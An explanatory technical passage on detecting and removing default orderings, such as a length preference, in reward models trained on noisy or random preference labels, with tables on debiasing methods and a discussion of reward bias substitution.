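These studies measured accuracy in mathematics and a few other tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show whether random rewards make ordinary chat answers longer or more heavily formatted. They do show that a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that a reward carried information. In the control by Fan and colleagues, the untrained reward model's arbitrary ordering might have favoured better answers, or the policy might have improved under any reward that varied between answers. A comparison run with freshly drawn random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

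## How can a default ordering be detected and removed?

Developers usually monitor a reward model's loss and pair accuracy. These figures can show that the model has learned little from its labels, but not how it ranks answers instead. To find that out, a developer has to compare the scores the model gives to different answers to the same prompt, ideally alongside those of a control model trained on random labels. Removing an unwanted ordering is harder, because removing a preference for length, for example, leaves other arbitrary preferences in place and adds no information about quality.

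### Loss, margins and accuracy

A held-out loss close to log 2, or 0.693, means the model predicts labels no better than chance. The labels may contain no information, or there may be too few of them. A low loss doesn't show that the labels are relevant, since a model can predict consistent but irrelevant labels almost perfectly.

A default ordering also barely changes the loss. Suppose a model scores the longer answer 0.1 higher in every pair and the labels are coin flips. Length then decides every ranking, but the average loss is 0.694, compared with 0.693 for a model that scores both answers equally.

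The spread of the margins shows how strongly a model separates answers. Small margins centred on zero, like those Wu found at a swap rate of 50%, suggest that the model learned little, but the remaining differences might still follow answer length. The spread also has to be compared with the spread before training, because a random head can already produce sizable score differences.

A reward model with higher pair accuracy than a length-only rule may have learned something besides length, but the comparison doesn't show how much the model relies on length. The WebGPT reward model beat the rule by about six percentage points, yet its scores still correlated strongly with length.

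### When the better answer is shorter

A simple improvement is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracies for about 5,000 test pairs from HH-RLHF, and the chosen answer was longer in 58% of them. The table compares standard reward models with models trained using the paper's debiasing method, FiMi-RM. The last column estimates how often each model would prefer the longer answer if the longer answer were the chosen one in half of the pairs.

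| Backbone and method | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 54% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 67% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 51% |

The standard Gemma model did worse than chance when the chosen answer was shorter, which its overall accuracy did not show. Scoring pairs separately by whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter would also help detect a length preference in a model trained on noise. If such a model picked the longer answer 60% of the time regardless of the label, it would score 60% when the chosen answer was longer and 40% when it was shorter, but 51.6% overall.

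The split requires no new labels, but it covers only one feature. It also can't show whether the model responds to length itself or to something that accompanies it, such as detail.

### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs, such as those Bharadwaj and colleagues built by rewriting answers, come closer to isolating a cause. The results need a human baseline, since people may like the change too.

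In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) looked for rankings that depended on length. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen or shorten answers without changing their meaning, and flagged a pair if more than half of the rewrites reversed the scoring model's ranking. They flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%), but they tested only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general.

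Rewriting an answer to change its length also changes its wording, so a model with tiny score differences may reverse its ranking for reasons unrelated to length. A useful control would be to rewrite the answers without changing their length and count the reversals again. This control is especially important for models trained on coin flips, because their score differences tend to be small.

### Comparing several models

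Comparing models on the same pairs can reveal damage that barely lowers pair accuracy. At a swap rate of 10%, Wu's pair accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but a statistical test on groups of five models detected the swaps at every rate, including 10% (p < 0.01). A test comparing one model with one clean model detected them in 64% of comparisons at 10% and in all of them at 20% or more.

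These tests are sensitive because many small changes in the same direction add up. At a 10% swap rate, the average fall in margin was 0.36 times the standard deviation of the changes. With 8,552 test pairs, the standard error of that ratio is only about 0.01.

Wu points out, though, that developers rarely have a clean model for comparison. Wu also doesn't report a test comparing two groups of clean models, which would show how often the method raises false alarms. Wu describes a real scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until people found it by manual inspection. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

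A developer without clean labels can still compare runs trained on coin flips. What their agreement means depends on what the runs share:

| What differs between runs | Possible causes of agreement above chance |
|---|---|
| Random head | Accidental patterns in the shared labels |
| Coin flips | The shared random head |
| Both | A head that isn't truly random, or real signal left in the labels |
| Both, and the backbone | Signal left in the labels, or a bias in the training setup |

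Six independent runs would all favour longer responses, or all favour shorter ones, by chance one time in 32, so fewer than six runs can't provide strong evidence of a default ordering by length.

### A shuffled-label control

The most direct test for a default ordering is to train the same reward model on random preference labels and score the same answers with it. Each pair's label needs its own coin flip, because many datasets always list the chosen answer first, which makes the labels identical, and shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

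The following protocol would separate fitted noise from an ordering that was there at the start:

1. Take one backbone and at least six random heads. Before training, score a fixed set of answers, with several per prompt and some rewritten to change only length or formatting.
2. From each head, train one model on new coin flips and another on the same coin flips reversed. Keep the order of the data and all other random choices the same.
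3. From each head, train a third model on the real labels.
4. Score the fixed set with every model and compare answers only within prompts. Don't use real labels to choose checkpoints for the coin-flip models.
5. Repeat with a second backbone.

In the linear calculation, reversing the labels reverses the fitted noise but doesn't change what remains of the starting weights. Half the sum of the two models' scores is therefore the contribution of the remaining starting weights, and half the difference is the noise. If one model scores a longer answer 0.3 above a shorter one and the other scores it 0.1 below, the starting weights contribute 0.1 and the noise is 0.2. With a trainable backbone the separation is only approximate, because some changes in the backbone don't reverse with the labels.

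If the starting part varies in sign from head to head, it is arbitrary, but if it always favours long answers, it has a systematic cause. By the earlier symmetry argument, new random heads can't produce this on average, so the developer should look for a head taken from a pretrained model or real labels that leaked into training. The models trained on real labels show how much the labels add to the preference. The protocol takes 18 training runs per backbone, which need little compute with a frozen backbone but a lot with full fine-tuning.

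### Better labels

The best remedy is to collect labels with more information. Recording a tie as a half-half label keeps the model from fitting a random winner. Labels can also record degrees of confidence. If a label is right with probability p, the ideal score difference between the preferred and rejected responses is log(p/(1 − p)).

Developers could estimate p, the probability that a label is right, by having the same comparisons judged twice. If both rounds of judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were equally noisy, "much better" labels were right about 85% of the time and "slightly better" labels about 71%, which gives ideal reward differences of 1.7 and 0.9. These estimates rest on few comparisons, and a developer would have to pay for the second round. Wu also suggests asking annotators how confident they are, but hasn't tested whether this improves reward models.

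Filtering weak pairs, or reversing their labels, requires computation instead of annotation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues needed ten reward models to identify the weakest pairs in HH-RLHF. The models might flag correct labels just because those labels favour short answers. Comparing how often the longer answer wins before and after filtering would give some warning of this.

### Losses that discount suspicious labels

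Some losses, like the one Ibarz and colleagues used, correct for a known swap rate. In the linear calculation, this correction undoes the shrinkage of the scores but doesn't change their order. At a swap rate of 50%, the labels contain no signal to restore.

Pan and colleagues instead let training ignore some labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. It matches labelled answers to the model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the two answers differ in meaning or if the label disagrees with the predicted score. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share and leaves out those with the largest mismatch. The researchers suggest setting this share to one minus the noise rate.

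They flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error on unaltered test labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Best of 15 other noise-robust methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

An existing method therefore gave most of the improvement over the ordinary loss. The experiment also used labels for single answers instead of pairs, and trained a small network on features from an existing reward model. Those features reflected earlier preference training, which may have made wrong labels easier to spot. The matching also takes more computation than an ordinary loss.

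Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Labels assigned by coin flip violate this assumption. With the matched share set to one half, the method would tend to keep labels that agree with the model's current predictions. If those predictions happened to favour long answers, training on the selected labels would strengthen that preference and could turn a weak default ordering into a confident one.

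### Taking length out of the score

FiMi-RM starts from a normally trained reward model. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, and the reward model's loss includes a penalty for correlating with the small network's predictions. The method can handle curved relationships between length and score. This helps because the scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off.

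Zhao and colleagues used the debiased models to pick the best of eight answers and measured the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts an AI judge's verdicts for length. With Qwen, the win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, while average length fell from 148 to 125 tokens. With Gemma, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%, while average length fell from 179 to 123 tokens. Debiasing requires extra training, and it lowered Qwen's pair accuracy by 0.4 points.

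Fein and colleagues avoid retraining altogether. They average the internal states for wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise versions, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p. Before the head scores a state h, they replace it with

h − (p · h)p

This technique removes the part of the state that lies along p. It reduced the effect of wordiness in all five of their reward models without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also worked for hedged language and answer position, but not for flattery or a preference for one language model's style. They conclude that a single direction doesn't capture those two.

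Counterfactual training is the most resource-intensive of these methods. When shortening answer A made the scoring model prefer answer B, Kim and colleagues trained their reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also added pairs in which the losing answer had the same length but worse content. They generated about 945,000 comparisons from 50,000 original pairs and used 412,000 of them. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers were slightly more than half as long.

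On pairs in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, their reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is only chance level. On RewardBench it was 50.6%. The method removed a strong preference for long answers, but these tests don't show that the model could recognise good ones. They therefore don't explain why the policy improved so much.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs to counter a bias toward jargon, vagueness and other features. This reduced average disagreement with people by 6.9 percentage points and barely changed performance on RewardBench.

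None of these methods can make a reward model trained on random labels useful. If the noise in its scores were spread equally across 100 directions, one of them length, removing the effect of length would reduce the variance by only 1%.

### Letting the model abstain

A reward model could instead leave answers unranked when there is too little evidence to rank them. In the linear calculation, 1,000 coin-flip pairs and 100 directions produce a typical score difference of about 0.63 on new pairs, with a standard error of the same size. A model that ranked two answers only when their scores differed by at least two standard errors would correctly leave about 95% of new pairs unranked.

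This rule assumes that training has removed the influence of the starting weights. With 160,800 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.05, but a head whose weights had barely changed could still produce differences of 0.45. The model's ordering would then be confident but arbitrary.

Training several models with different heads guards against a default ordering. Five independent models would rank a pair the same way by chance only one time in 16, so requiring unanimity would leave 94% of pairs unranked. This method requires five training runs and fails when the models share a bias, as those trained by Eisenstein and colleagues did.

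### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can push a policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. Features of answers are correlated, so changing the reward for one feature also changes how much of the others the policy produces.

Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.4, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. If the reward for length made answers one standard deviation longer, it also lowered confidence by 0.4 standard deviations. Removing the reward for length raises confidence by the same amount, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

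Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't reveal such a shift. They construct four starting policies whose scores on the test set are identical, even with access to the true reward. The same correction improves the first policy without side effects, improves the second but strengthens a different bias, replaces one bias with another in the third without improving quality, and lowers quality in the fourth.

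They also prove that one can distinguish these outcomes by measuring true quality and every other unwanted feature in the trained policies' answers. Because nobody has a complete list of features or a perfect measure of quality, they recommend running Best-of-N or brief reinforcement learning from at least two starting policies, while tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

In the length-penalty experiment, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended factual questions but didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

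The large fall in accuracy doesn't show that removing a measured bias causes substitution. The penalty was a fixed amount of up to 0.08 points per token and wasn't based on an estimate of how much the reward model favoured length. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, so accuracy could have fallen even without a preference for confidence. Flattery didn't change significantly, although in a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight language models, the answers that endorsed a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter.

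They also tested published corrections. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers on a set of general instructions, and three of those preferences were stronger than the original ones. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. A pooled correlation can therefore make a correction look successful even when it has strengthened the length preference within prompts.

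Fein and colleagues' direction-removal method was more robust and still improved results for four of the five reward models. But published evidence often can't show whether corrections have side effects. Of 30 studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, 12 reported better policies without measuring enough other features to rule out substitution.

Length is sometimes a legitimate sign of quality. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for them. Forcing the correlation between length and reward to zero could therefore penalise useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their framework counts the resulting loss of quality as overcorrection.

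The reply therefore changes the goal of debiasing more than it answers their objection. Fein and colleagues, for example, aim only to stop wordiness from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, not to make the model completely indifferent to length. Coin-flip labels provide no evidence that a reward model's length preference is justified. To decide how much of that preference to keep, a developer would need human judgements of answers that match in content but differ in length.
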